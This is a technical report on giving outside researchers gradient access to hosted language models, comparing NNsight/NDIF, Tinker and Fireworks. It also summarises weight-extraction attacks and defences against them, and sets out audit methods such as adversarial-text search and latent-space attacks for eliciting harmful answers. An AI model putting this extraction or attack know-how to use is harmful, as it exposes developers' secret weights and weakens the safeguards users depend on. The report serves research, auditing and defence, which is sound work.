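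Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare NDIF with Petals, a peer-to-peer system whose participants share processors. Petals sends the model's hidden states back to the user, who makes any changes locally. The two systems ran ordinary text prediction at similar speeds, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations, because it made the changes on the servers running the model. If the residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token, sending one layer's activations for 1,000 tokens means transferring 16 MB in each direction.

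Newer versions of NNsight run the researcher's Python code directly. According to NNsight's *llms.md*, a guide for AI coding agents, the library takes the code from a marked block and runs it in a separate thread. The thread pauses whenever the code accesses an activation and resumes once the model has computed it. Researchers can therefore use ordinary loops and conditions, such as changing a layer only if its activations exceed some value.

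This is the uploaded-code design, with the risk that a stranger's program runs next to the model. The server apparently limits what the program may import, since the remote execution chapter of NDIF's technical document has a section on a whitelist of Python modules. NDIF also has less to protect than a commercial host because it serves open models, and the project page by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues lists access to the weights among the library's features. Its success shows that the design is practical for research, but not that a developer could safely offer it for a model with secret weights.

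### Writing a backward pass

In NNsight, the gradients of the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit with respect to two layers of GPT-2 take a few lines:

```
with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    early = model.transformer.h[4].output
    late = model.transformer.h[9].output
    scores = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    objective = scores[rome] - scores[paris]
    with objective.backward():
        late_grad = late.grad.save()
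        early_grad = early.grad.save()
```

`rome` and `paris` are token IDs. The outer block runs the forward pass. Its first two lines name the activations, and the next two compute the objective from the logits at the last position. The inner block runs the backward pass and saves both gradients. The code follows the pattern on the PyPI page for *nnsight* 0.8.4, which instead uses the sum of all the logits as the objective.

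NNsight code has to access activations in the order the model computes them, then read their gradients in reverse order. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* gives an example of a program that fails because it reads the logits before it first accesses a layer's output.

The NNsight guide also marks each activation as requiring a gradient, which the package page does not. Remote users are safer including this step, since the host may have frozen the weights. They should also run the backward pass inside the block. A researcher working locally can save the activations and logits and differentiate later, but tensors downloaded from a server lack the record of operations that a backward pass follows.

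NNsight runs on PyTorch, so the objective can be anything PyTorch can differentiate. To explain a probe's score, the researcher reads the activation at the probe's layer, takes its dot product with the probe and starts the backward pass from the result. The researcher doesn't need a seed vector because the objective is defined directly in the code.

Code in the inner block can also change the gradients. Setting the gradient at an MLP's output to zero stops gradients from flowing through that MLP to earlier layers, and GradDrop repeats this for each layer. Multiplying a gradient by one half gives RelP's rule for two vectors that an MLP multiplies together. NNsight gives access to individual operations inside a module, such as the call that computes attention, but not to the steps inside an operation that runs as a single unit. Researchers can therefore apply these rules at some points that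 the model's programmers did not expose.

Support for second derivatives is less certain. The guide explains how to keep the forward pass's stored values after one backward pass, so that a second backward pass can start from another objective. Differentiating a gradient also requires the software to record the operations of the backward pass, and the guide gives no example of this. Second derivatives can still be approximated from differences between gradients at nearby activations.

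Many methods need several runs, and on a shared server each request may wait in a queue. NNsight's sessions combine the runs into one request and pass values from one run to the next without downloading them. A researcher can average gradients over ten points along a path, or train a steering vector for a hundred steps, and receive only the final result. Since the training loop is the researcher's own code, the host doesn't have to provide an option for each training setting.

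### Remote runs and vLLM

Sources disagree about whether backward passes work remotely. Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a third-party guide, lists gradients as unsupported both on NDIF and with vLLM, an engine for fast text generation.

NDIF's own material, however, suggests that it supports gradients remotely. Its technical document has a section called "Gradients Remotely". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include gradients and changes to their flow among the experiments that researchers can express, and say that adding one setting sends an experiment to the server. The PyPI page likewise describes the remote version as the same code. A user's post, *The loss is 0,but why the gradients are not 0?*, describes code that multiplies gradients by steering vectors, following Venhoff and colleagues, and runs through NDIF so that it works on a laptop instead of a machine with 40 GB of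 graphics memory.

Remote gradients therefore very probably work, and Smithery's guide may describe an older version. Before running a large experiment, a researcher can check by sending one short request to the model they plan to use.

The evidence on vLLM agrees with Smithery. A diagram in NDIF's technical document shows that a researcher's code can run at the forward pass, the logits and the sampling of a token, but it shows no backward stage. The vLLM examples in NNsight's guide read logits, set an MLP's output to zero and collect sampled tokens, but never compute a gradient. Researchers can use such a system for exact activation patching and for steering with a finished vector, but not for attribution patching or for training the vector.

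*vLLM-Lens*, another interpretability tool built on vLLM, gives access only to the residual stream, but it handles very large models. A full evaluation on Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion weights, took about four and a half minutes on four machines. The tool's developers suggest NNsight or TransformerLens, another interpretability library, for methods that need more than the residual stream.

### Fine-tuning services

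Tinker accepts text as tokens, along with the target tokens and the numbers that the chosen loss requires. Its documentation by Thinking Machines describes three named losses: cross-entropy, PPO and importance sampling. The last of these is

−Σ (p/q) A,

where p is a token's current probability, q is the probability recorded when the model generated it, and A is the advantage. As with PPO, a researcher who sets q to the current probability can use A as an unrestricted weight. Importance sampling is safer for this purpose because it doesn't clip the ratio, so a q that is 25% too low only makes the token's weight a third too large.

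The service returns the log-probability of each target token and the summed loss. It keeps the gradients with respect to the trainable weights on the server, and the loss inputs do not let the user change an activation or request its gradient.

Even with a custom loss, the host returns no gradient to the researcher. The researcher's machine computes only the gradient of the loss with respect to the log-probabilities, which Thinking Machines' client sends to the server as weights.

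Fireworks AI offers custom losses through the same client library and the same two calls. Its trainer returns one log-probability per token position, and the loss function runs on the customer's machine.

According to Fireworks' *Loss Functions* guide, a custom loss can use a text's hidden states instead of its log-probabilities, after the service either averages them over positions or selects the last one. This provides a limited form of the seed vector, because the customer's machine computes a gradient with respect to the pooled vector and the server continues the backward pass from there.

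The pooling restricts which seeds are possible. If the average over T positions is e and the loss has gradient g with respect to e, every position receives the same seed, g/T. A probe that reads one token in the middle of a text needs a seed at that position alone. The researcher can get it by cutting the text off after that token and selecting the last position, because later tokens don't affect earlier activations in these models. But the call has no setting for the layer, so it can't be used with a probe trained on layer 12 of a 40-layer model. It also again updates the weights instead of returning a gradient to the researcher.

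A researcher might try to work backwards from the updates. The Fireworks example uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient, and lets the customer set its learning rate η and a small constant ε. On the first step, a weight with gradient g moves by

−η g/(|g| + ε).

When the optimizer's ε is close to zero, gradients of 0.5 and 0.02 produce steps of the same size, so the steps show only the gradients' signs. With ε = 100, the steps are proportional to the gradients to within half a percent. If a service let customers choose an ε this large and download the weights before and after the step, the difference would reveal the weight gradients. But these are sums of products gₜaₜᵀ over all token positions, where gₜ is the gradient at a matrix's output and aₜ is its input. To separate the positions, customers would need the activations, which the service doesn't return.

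Neither service can therefore run the attribution methods covered here. For optimization, both let a researcher train weights towards almost any objective on the output. This can change behaviour much as a steering vector does, but it doesn't give the researcher a direction in the residual stream.

### The computation in a gradient request

For each token, a matrix with N weights takes about 2N arithmetic operations in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition per weight. In the backward pass, computing the gradient for the matrix's input takes another 2N, and computing the gradient for its weights takes 2N more. In training, the backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. When the weights are frozen, the host can skip their gradients, and the two passes take about the same amount of computation.

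This lowers Nanda's estimate for attribution patching. Its two forward passes and one backward pass are equivalent to about three forward passes instead of four. Integrated gradients with ten points takes the equivalent of about 20 forward passes instead of 30. If a researcher needs the gradient only at layer 60 of an 80-layer model, the backward pass can stop there, after a quarter of the layers.

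Tinker's figures fit this account. A custom loss adds one forward pass, and Thinking Machines puts the total at 1.5 times the ordinary computation. That ratio holds if the backward pass takes as much computation as the forward pass, since there are then three equal passes instead of two. If the backward pass took twice as much, the ratio would be about 1.33. The wall time can rise threefold, and in that worst case at least half of that time comes from scheduling, which a host could improve without changing what it offers. Fireworks gives the same two figures, but they may not be an independent measurement because it uses the same client library.

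Long texts increase the computation needed for the backward pass because of attention. Attention multiplies queries by keys, which are both activations, so the backward pass has to compute a gradient for each. This takes about twice the computation of the forward multiplication, even with frozen weights.

In a layer with a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and the standard 12 × 8,192² (about 805 million) weights, the weight matrices take 1.6 billion operations per token in the forward pass. The products within attention add 1% at 1,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, they take as many operations as the matrices, and the backward pass takes about 1.5 times as many operations as the forward pass.

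A host can process gradient requests from several users together by adding their objectives and running one backward pass on the sum. Each user's activations affect only that user's objective, so the gradient for those activations is the same as in a separate run. Weight gradients don't separate this way because all users share the weights. Requests for activation gradients are therefore easier to serve in bulk than fine-tuning, as long as each user's edits apply only to that user's texts.

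### Memory

The backward pass needs values from the forward pass. To compute gradients with respect to activations, an ordinary transformer layer has to keep the inputs to its two normalization steps, the queries, keys, values and attention output, and the expanded MLP vector before the nonlinear function. If the MLP expands the residual stream fourfold, these total ten vectors of the stream's width per token. Weight gradients also require the inputs to the weight matrices, which add about six more.

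For 1,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and a stream of 8,192 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, the sizes are as follows:

| Values kept during the forward pass | Size |
|---|---|
| Keys and values, which text generation keeps anyway | 2.6 GB |
| All values for activation gradients | 13 GB |
| All values for activation and weight gradients | 21 GB |
| Only the residual stream before each layer | 1.3 GB |

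The weights of such a model take about 129 GB. A gradient request for one short text therefore increases memory use by about a tenth, and ten such texts at once would double it. A server that fills its spare memory with other users' generation requests has to set some aside for gradient requests.

In the usual compromise, shown in the last row of the table, the host keeps only the residual stream before each layer and recomputes the rest of a layer when the backward pass reaches it. The recomputed values take up another 164 MB at any one time. This method cuts memory by about nine tenths and adds at most one forward pass, so a gradient takes about three forward passes of computation instead of two. Neither the remaining memory nor the added computation is prohibitive. Memory also depends on how far back the gradient goes. For a steering vector at layer 60, the host needs to store values only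 for the 20 layers above it, which take about 3.3 GB without recomputation.

### Engines built for generation

Existing servers are harder to adapt than these figures suggest, because companies usually serve their models with software that has no backward pass. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a library for training language models, describes a common workaround. A vLLM server generates text on one group of processors while the training program runs on another, with four processors in each group in the example. A developer who wanted to offer gradients could likewise keep the fast engine for generation and run a second copy of the model in software that supports differentiation.

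The sampling copy and the training copy of the model don't compute exactly the same probabilities. Thinking Machines gives such differences as the reason for its importance-sampling loss. In interpretability work, a gradient from the training copy describes a slightly different run from the one that produced the text. This is probably harmless when a behaviour is stable, but it could matter where a tiny change decides which token comes next. The host should therefore return the training copy's log-probabilities with the gradient, so that researchers can compare them with those from sampling.

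Fused attention is a second obstacle. The ordinary calculation stores an attention pattern, a table of how much each token attends to every earlier one. For the 1,000-token text above, the patterns of all heads would take about 10 GB. At 10,000 tokens they would take about 1 TB, because the size grows with the square of the length. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention compute this table in small blocks and discard each one after use. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* explains that the scores and patterns therefore never exist as ordinary tensors, so a tool can't capture them without changing how the model computes attention.

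Fused attention still supports gradients if the kernel has a backward version, which recomputes the attention pattern block by block and returns gradients with respect to the queries, keys and values. But a researcher can't directly read the pattern, overwrite it or hold it constant, and has to work through the queries and keys instead.

Users who load a model themselves can choose an implementation of attention that stores the attention pattern, as NNsight's guide explains. On a shared server, the host chooses for everyone. It could keep the fused implementation as the default and, on request, switch to the slower one for short texts.

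Many hosts also quantize their models, storing weights with fewer bits to save memory. PyTorch supports automatic differentiation only for certain number formats, including 16-bit and 32-bit floating point, so it can't compute a gradient with respect to weights stored as integers. This limit matters less for activation gradients, which require only Wᵀg. If the host's software has a backward version of the operation, it can convert W to 16 bits, multiply, and discard the converted copy.

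Quantized activations are a greater difficulty. If the model rounds 3.4 to 3, a small change in the input leaves the output at 3, so the true derivative is zero and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. Software for training such models usually replaces the backward rule and copies the gradient across the rounding step, much like the pass-through rule of Marks and colleagues for sparse autoencoders. This is sensible because rounding errors tend to average out, but researchers need to know that the host has applied this rule to their gradients before they add any of their own. An exact patch on the quantized model would show how much the approximation matters.

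### The systems compared

In the following table, "none" means that the system's documentation describes no such option.

| System | Gradients returned | Objectives | Write access | Backward rules | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight, locally or on NDIF | Any activation that the code can read | Any differentiable function of outputs or activations | Inputs and outputs of any module | User can overwrite, scale or block gradients | No documented example; differences between gradients |
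| NNsight on vLLM | None | None | Module outputs | None | None |
| vLLM-Lens | None | None | Residual stream only | None | None |
| Tinker | None; the server applies weight gradients | Three named losses, or any function of the target tokens' log-probabilities | None | None | None |
| Fireworks | None; the server applies weight gradients | Cross-entropy, or any function of log-probabilities or pooled hidden states | None | None | None |

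## What returned gradients reveal about the weights

Fine-tuning services such as Tinker compute gradients but keep them on the server. The main reason for a host to limit the gradients it returns is that they depend on the weights, so a user who collects enough of them might work out secret weights or build a close copy of the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) notes that broad access to a system may conflict with keeping it secure.

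Researchers have rebuilt small image classifiers from gradients and recovered the last layer of commercial language models without them. There is much less evidence about the inner layers of large language models. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, including gradients, and none of the attacks targets a language model.

### Why a gradient reveals more than an output

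Gradients reveal the weights most clearly at the end of the model. As in the three-token model, the gradient of a logit difference with respect to the final normalized activation h is one row of the unembedding matrix minus another. If h has 8,192 entries, the gradient contains 8,192 numbers, each the difference between two weights. The logit difference itself is a single number, the dot product of h with this gradient.

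At an earlier layer, the backward pass has also multiplied this row difference by the derivatives of every layer in between. Those derivatives depend on the text as well as the weights, so the gradient mixes weights from many layers and changes with the text. It still contains information about the weights, but that information is much harder to separate out.

A host reveals more about a weight matrix if it returns values on both sides of it. If g is the gradient at the output of a matrix W, the gradient at its input is Wᵀg, and each pair of gradients gives linear equations for the entries of W. Activations can reveal a matrix in the same way, since the forward pass turns an input activation a into Wa.

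A model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers has about 64 billion weights in its layers. The residual-stream gradients for a 1,000-token text contain 655 million numbers, so about 100 texts return as many numbers as there are weights. If the host returned only one summed score per head and MLP, reaching that total would take about 12 million texts. These figures give a rough sense of scale, but they don't show how many texts an attacker would need, because many of the numbers are redundant and a useful copy doesn't require every weight.

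### Small networks rebuilt from gradients

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies services that explain a classifier's decision by returning the gradient of its output with respect to its input. For a linear model, f(x) = w · x, this gradient is w, so one request reveals the whole model.

The paper also proves a result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a network is linear wherever the same neurons are active, and its gradient there is the sum of those neurons' weighted contributions. For example, the gradient of f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁) + 3 ReLU(x₂) is (2, 0) where only x₁ is positive and (2, 3) where both inputs are positive. The difference, (0, 3), is the second neuron's contribution.

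For a network with d inputs and h hidden neurons, by the theorem, on the order of h log h gradient requests are enough, with high probability, to build a network with identical outputs. With outputs alone, it would take at least on the order of dh requests. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 78,500 weights. A request that returns the gradient and the output gives 785 numbers, so the minimum is 100 requests, compared with 78,500 if each request returned only the output.

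Returned gradients only make reconstruction more efficient, since Milli and colleagues also show that d additional outputs are enough to estimate a gradient. A user who can send only text to a language model can't estimate gradients this way, because tokens don't change in small steps, but a user with write access to embeddings or activations can. If a host withheld gradients but allowed arbitrary writes, the user would need several thousand outputs to estimate each gradient, but this wouldn't rule out reconstruction.

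Milli and colleagues trained copies of a classifier to match either its outputs alone or both its outputs and its gradients. For a convolutional network that recognizes handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 requests with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. Copying the same kind of network for small photographs took 100 requests with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of requests only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 was trained to copy a VGG11. The experiments measured the copies' accuracy, which can be high even if their weights differ from the original's.

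MEGEX, one of the attacks in the review by Oksuz and colleagues, generates its own inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to supply suitable images. With gradients, it reached 81% accuracy on photographs after 2.5 million requests, while a similar attack without gradients took 20 million.

The theorem covers a network with a single hidden layer, which is much simpler than a modern transformer. The proof also assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, so the network can't have more neurons than input dimensions. A transformer's MLP often has four times as many neurons as input dimensions.

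*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives five reasons why methods of this kind don't scale to production language models. The models take tokens as input, use activation functions other than ReLU, contain attention and normalization, are orders of magnitude larger, and return outputs of limited precision. A service that offered gradients and write access would remove the first obstacle, and precise gradients could reduce the last, but the other three would remain.

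### The last layer of production models

Carlini and colleagues recovered part of several OpenAI models from ordinary outputs. They could do this because the final activation has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits can't all vary independently. In the three-token model, for instance, the third logit always equals the second minus half of the first. Relationships like this reveal the width of the residual stream and the unembedding matrix, except for an unknown mixing of the matrix's columns.

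For the models ada and babbage, the researchers found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 and recovered the matrix for $4 and $12. Once they corrected for the unknown mixing, the recovered weights were nearly identical to the true ones. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo but did not extract the matrices, to keep the weights secure. They estimated that extraction would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

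Outputs contain further information about this layer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that outputs lie on an ellipse whose parameters correspond to the layer's singular values, rotation and bias, although extracting the ellipse is hard. But Carlini and colleagues prove that outputs can't determine the matrix exactly, because models with different matrices can produce the same outputs. Gradients with respect to the final activation would remove this ambiguity, since their entries are in the model's own coordinates.

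The practical harm from exposing this layer appears small. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate consequences and no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer. Even so, OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers told them about the attack. The attack relied on log-probabilities and on logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Access to both made the attack ten times cheaper, so the researchers suggested that providers could forbid requests that combine them.

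*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same weakness but argues that providers don't need to change their practices. It finds that some protections are insufficient, while more effective ones block legitimate uses or are expensive. It adds that the leaked information can help customers detect when a provider has changed a model.

A gradient service would reopen this leak even if it returned no gradients near the output. To compute the weights for a custom loss, researchers need the log-probabilities of tokens they choose, and these reveal the same information more directly than logit bias did. A host that returns many log-probabilities has little reason to withhold gradients just to protect the last layer.

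### Neurons inside a transformer

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) assumes that a user can send any vector to one of a transformer's MLPs and read its raw output. A host would allow this if it offered unrestricted reads and writes at that point. The user receives no gradients, but the curvature of the MLP's outputs contains a separate term for each neuron, which depends on the direction of that neuron's input weights.

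Researchers tested small image transformers with 64 numbers in the residual stream and 128 neurons per MLP. From 8,193 outputs, they recovered the neurons' directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.919 for GELU models and 0.940 for models with SiLU, another smooth activation function. With 12,000 more outputs, they fitted the remaining weights and put the copied MLP into the original model. The altered model made the same prediction as the original on over 92% of images.

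The number of outputs grows with the square of the width, so the same formula gives about 134 million for a width of 8,192. The method also doesn't yet cover gated MLPs, which multiply two computed vectors and are common in modern language models. The result shows that raw access around an MLP can reveal its weights, but it doesn't establish how much work that would take in a large language model.

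Hasan and Vassilev had to estimate the curvature from thousands of outputs. A host that returned Hessian-vector products for internal objectives would provide it directly, which is another reason against offering second derivatives. For attribution, exact patching often makes those products unnecessary.

### Ways to return less

Each restriction on a service's answers leaves different methods usable:

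| What the host returns | Methods that still work | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Scores along differences between real runs | Attribution patching, edge scores, integrated gradients between two prompts | Training on the researcher's machine |
| Gradients at a few middle layers | Steering vectors and feature scores at those layers | Soft prompts, circuits that span the model |
| A limited number of gradients | Small attribution studies, a few steering vectors | Long soft-prompt runs, large searches |
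| Gradients with moderate noise or rounding | Steering vectors, rankings of the largest effects | Small effects, differences between nearby gradients |
| Text and loss values from vectors trained on the host | Steering vectors and soft prompts with supported losses | Direct analysis of the trained vectors |

### Scores and the choice of direction

The host can compute attribution patching scores itself and return only those. Each score is the dot product of the gradient and an activation difference. How much a user can learn about the gradient from the scores depends on who chooses that difference. If the gradient is (0.5, −2), a user who requests scores along (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets 0.5 and −2, which is the whole gradient. Similarly, scores along 8,192 independent directions that the user knows determine a gradient of 8,192 numbers.

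Scores reveal less when the direction is the difference between the activations for two real inputs and the host doesn't disclose it. If that difference is (3, 1), the score is −0.5. The user sees only the score, which depends on two vectors they don't know, and infinitely many pairs of vectors would give the same result. This protection weakens if the host also returns the activations, because the user then knows the direction and can change it by choosing another comparison text.

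Letting users write to activations requires the same caution as returning gradients, because a user who can add any vector can estimate the slope in any direction from the change in the objective. But exact patching needs only an activation from another run, and EAP-IG needs only mixtures of two prompts' embeddings. For these methods, the host can accept two texts and a mixing proportion instead of a vector. Researchers can still check their attribution scores against exact effects this way.

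Sparse autoencoders make the restriction harder to apply. A researcher who uploads a dictionary chooses all its directions, so the host would have to approve the dictionary or supply its own. Even an approved dictionary can expose the gradient if its directions are public and the host returns a derivative for every feature, because a dictionary usually has more features than the activation has entries. Returning scores only for active features reveals less. Similarly, the host can reveal less in a search for prompt tokens by returning the best candidates without their scores.

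An optimizer on the researcher's machine needs every entry of the gradient to update every entry of a steering vector. A few scores can't supply them all, and returning enough scores to do so would amount to returning the gradient itself.

### Limits on layers, requests and precision

If researchers need the gradient vector, the host can offer it at only a few middle layers. This excludes the end of the model, where gradients are closest to the raw weights and only a shallow network separates a vector the user writes from the output. It also avoids returning values on both sides of the same matrix. A single layer would be too restrictive, because the choice of layer strongly affected the steering vectors that Wu and colleagues trained.

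Attackers can also use input gradients to find adversarial inputs, which is another reason to withhold the gradients. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes earlier work that used a copied model to find such inputs.

Request limits slow extraction but don't clearly separate it from research. Training one steering vector can take 216 gradients, and choosing the settings can take hundreds of runs. Milli and colleagues copied small classifiers with only 10 to 100 gradient requests. Copying a large language model would presumably take far more, but these experiments don't establish a safe limit. Users can also spread requests over several accounts, and Carlini and colleagues warn that tracking requests across accounts creates privacy risks.

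Monitoring has to cover a user's requests over time. As *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out, each request in an extraction attack can look plausible, while the evidence builds up over many requests. Such monitoring should be easier in a research programme with a small number of identified users than in a public service.

Noise and rounding are weak protections by themselves. When Hasan and Vassilev rounded the MLP's outputs to four decimal places, the average similarity of the recovered directions fell from 0.92 to 0.33. Adapting the attack brought the similarity back to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with random noise. In another attack that Oksuz and colleagues review, perturbing the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

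Processing the gradients gives mixed results. Milli and colleagues found that gradients averaged over slightly altered inputs were almost as useful for copying a model as unprocessed ones. In the MEGEX experiments, averaged gradients and integrated gradients helped on simpler images but were less effective on the photographs. A researcher's optimizer can tolerate some random noise because the noise partly averages out over many steps. An attacker can also average it out, unless the host returns the same noise each time a request is repeated.

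### Keeping the computation on the host

For optimization, the host can run the training itself and keep the trained vector. The researcher would receive a name for the vector, use it to steer the model, and see only text and loss values. Returning the vector would weaken this protection, because one step of plain gradient descent from zero produces a multiple of the gradient. A host that returns vectors should therefore control the optimizer and the number of steps. A host that keeps them needs to offer a separate function for comparing vectors, since researchers can't do so themselves.

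Running the researcher's own code inside the developer's environment would preserve almost every method covered here. But a program that can read activations and gradients can also copy them into its results, so the protection would depend on what the host allows to leave. The host could, for example, limit each job to a fixed number of scores and have someone review anything larger. A table of head scores is easier to review than an array of millions of numbers, where a reviewer couldn't readily tell an analysis from a copy of the gradients.

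## What researchers and auditors say they need

Published surveys and audit proposals give good reasons to open a model's internals to outsiders, but they describe gradients in only a phrase or two and don't specify which activations and objectives a service should support. The most precise definition covers gradients with respect to weights, while most of the methods in this report use gradients with respect to activations or input embeddings.

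### A survey of papers and researchers

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what outside researchers need from an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model. They collected 66 AI safety papers in April 2023 and recorded the kinds of access each used. They also interviewed 12 researchers, six working on alignment, four on evaluations and two on interpretability.

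Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models that the researchers or their organization had built, 9 studied open models, and 2 studied both. None relied on an API alone. No API from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google returned activations or gradients at the time, so the papers reflect the access researchers had, which may differ from the access they would have asked a host to provide.

In the interpretability papers, researchers read and changed activations slightly more often than other internals. Bucknall and Trager list access to weights and activations as the main requirement for interpretability. They associate gradients with robustness research, which studies how models perform under attack and on unfamiliar inputs. The robustness group contains only seven papers, too few to establish much about who needs gradients.

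The survey also came too early for most of the methods covered here. Nanda published his post on attribution patching a month before the survey's data collection, and AtP\*, sparse feature circuits and steering vectors trained with BiPO date from 2024. One interviewee said "all the techniques are based on activations", which leaves open whether researchers need only the values of activations or their gradients too. Another wanted to pass a gradient through a layer to study how models store facts, but thought this access would expose the weights.

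### A definition based on weights

Bucknall and Trager define gradient access as seeing the gradients of a given loss "with respect to model weights on a given input", without applying the update. Tinker and Fireworks don't offer this, because they keep their gradients on the server. But two of the three examples Bucknall and Trager cite don't fit the definition. Attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations, and feature visualization, which adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron, uses gradients with respect to the image. They probably had broader access in mind, but an engineer who followed the definition literally would return the wrong gradients for these two methods.

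A weight's gradient sums the contributions of all token positions, so the effects that attribution is meant to find can cancel out. Suppose a weight multiplies an activation of 1 at each of two tokens, and the gradient at its output is 2 at the first token and −2 at the second. The weight's gradient is 2 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, even though the objective is sensitive to both positions.

A researcher who can also read the activations can sometimes recover each token's output gradient from the summed weight gradient. Suppose the output depends on two inputs, with activations (1, 0) at the first token and (1, 1) at the second, and the output gradients are 2 and −2. The gradient for the two weights is then 2 × (1, 0) − 2 × (1, 1) = (0, −2). Only the second token contributes to the second entry, so the researcher can infer that its output gradient is −2, and the first entry then gives 2 for the first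 token. This works whenever the activations at different positions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs as tokens. If the activations are nearly parallel, rounding errors can make the result inaccurate.

The workaround of returning weight gradients instead of activation gradients also sends much more data than necessary. At 2 bytes per number, the weight gradients of a model with 8 billion weights take 16 GB per text. The residual-stream gradients for 1,000 tokens take about 0.26 GB in a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers. The workaround doesn't protect the host much either, since users who can read activations can often recover the activation gradients from the weight gradients.

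Steering vectors are a partial exception. Some models add a trained constant, called a bias, to an MLP's output at every position. The gradient for this bias is the sum of the residual-stream gradients over positions, which is the same gradient needed to train a steering vector added at every position. A researcher could train the vector by repeatedly updating the bias, if the host allowed it. But many recent models have no such biases, and the method can't steer only selected tokens.

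Weight gradients include a gradient for each row of the embedding table, which could help a search for real tokens. They don't work for soft prompts, because a soft prompt's vectors are not in the table. Bucknall and Trager list changing embeddings as a separate kind of access, which would let a researcher insert these vectors, but they don't list gradients with respect to them.

Bucknall and Trager's two categories of custom functions might fill part of the gap. One lets researchers compute something from the model's internal values, and the other lets them change those values. If the host's software recorded the operations needed for a backward pass, a function at the end of the model could compute an objective and differentiate it, much as NNsight code does. But Bucknall and Trager describe both as running during a forward pass, so a host could support exact patching and steering with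 a precomputed vector without offering activation gradients.

### How far sampling goes

Bucknall and Trager don't include gradients in their core recommendations for a research API. They recommend more information about models, access to logits and sampling settings, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. They leave out reading and changing internals because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were at an early stage.

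Several interviewees supported starting with sampling. One thought cheap and extensive sampling could answer important safety questions with fairly high confidence. Another said plenty of easy work remained in testing models through their inputs and outputs. Two interviewees doubted anyone would know what to do with the internals of the largest models. Of the 15 evaluation papers in the survey, five used only an API.

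The evidence for sampling is strongest for questions about what a model does. Sampling can show that a model gives a dangerous answer, for example, but not which attention heads contributed to it. Zhang and colleagues have since run attribution patching on a model with 32 billion weights, so the doubts about large models are partly out of date. But the method has failed in some models, which justifies caution about using its results for safety claims.

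One interviewee described an API that would not return internal values. The researcher would submit a question, the model's current answer, the desired answer and an optimization algorithm, and the host would apply the algorithm to chosen components, much as if the model were being trained on the host. The interviewee objected that even this API would reveal how many attention and MLP layers the model has. To hide this, the host would have to prevent researchers from choosing components by name, which would also rule out most attribution studies.

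### The case for white-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for giving auditors gradients. It compares black-box access, where auditors only send inputs and observe outputs, with white-box access, which includes weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. Auditors can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Gradients help auditors search for the worst cases, and a model's internals can provide evidence about what information it contains.

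Casper and colleagues discuss gradients mainly as a way to create adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. For images, an attacker can follow the gradient with respect to the pixels. For text, the paper describes methods that approximate sampling with a differentiable function, optimize embeddings and convert them to text, or use gradients to choose promising edits.

Latent-space attacks change activations instead of the input. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are easier to trigger this way because activations represent the relevant concepts more directly. If a model withstands such attacks, auditors have stronger evidence that it will behave safely in the worst case. A successful attack is harder to interpret, since it may produce activations that no real text could cause.

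These uses, together with gradient-based explanations of individual decisions and two kinds of access that return no gradients, lead to different requests. The objectives in this table are typical choices, because Casper and colleagues don't specify them:

| Audit task | Gradients returned | Typical objective | Required changes to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for adversarial text | Input embeddings, or scores for candidate tokens | Log-probability of a harmful answer | None |
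| Latent-space attack | A chosen layer, at each position | Log-probability of a harmful answer | A vector added at each position |
| Explanation with integrated gradients | Input embeddings | Log-probability of the model's decision | Embeddings between a baseline and the text |
| Classifier trained on activations | None | None | None |
| Fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities | None, since the host updates the weights | Log-probability of example answers | None |

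A likelihood service could therefore cover the typical objectives if it returned the right gradients and accepted changes to the run. An auditor searching for text that activates a deception probe would also need an objective defined on activations.

The table of techniques in Casper and colleagues' paper lists latent-space attacks under access to weights and activations, separately from the techniques that need gradients. Their text, however, describes using gradients to optimize these attacks. A host that relied only on the table might let auditors change activations but not compute the gradients needed to choose the changes.

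Their main example of an interpretability audit requires no gradients from the host. An auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. The auditor can download the model's activations and locally train a classifier to tell from them whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a sample of unbiased answers, but it isn't proof, because the model might represent the information in a form the classifier can't detect.

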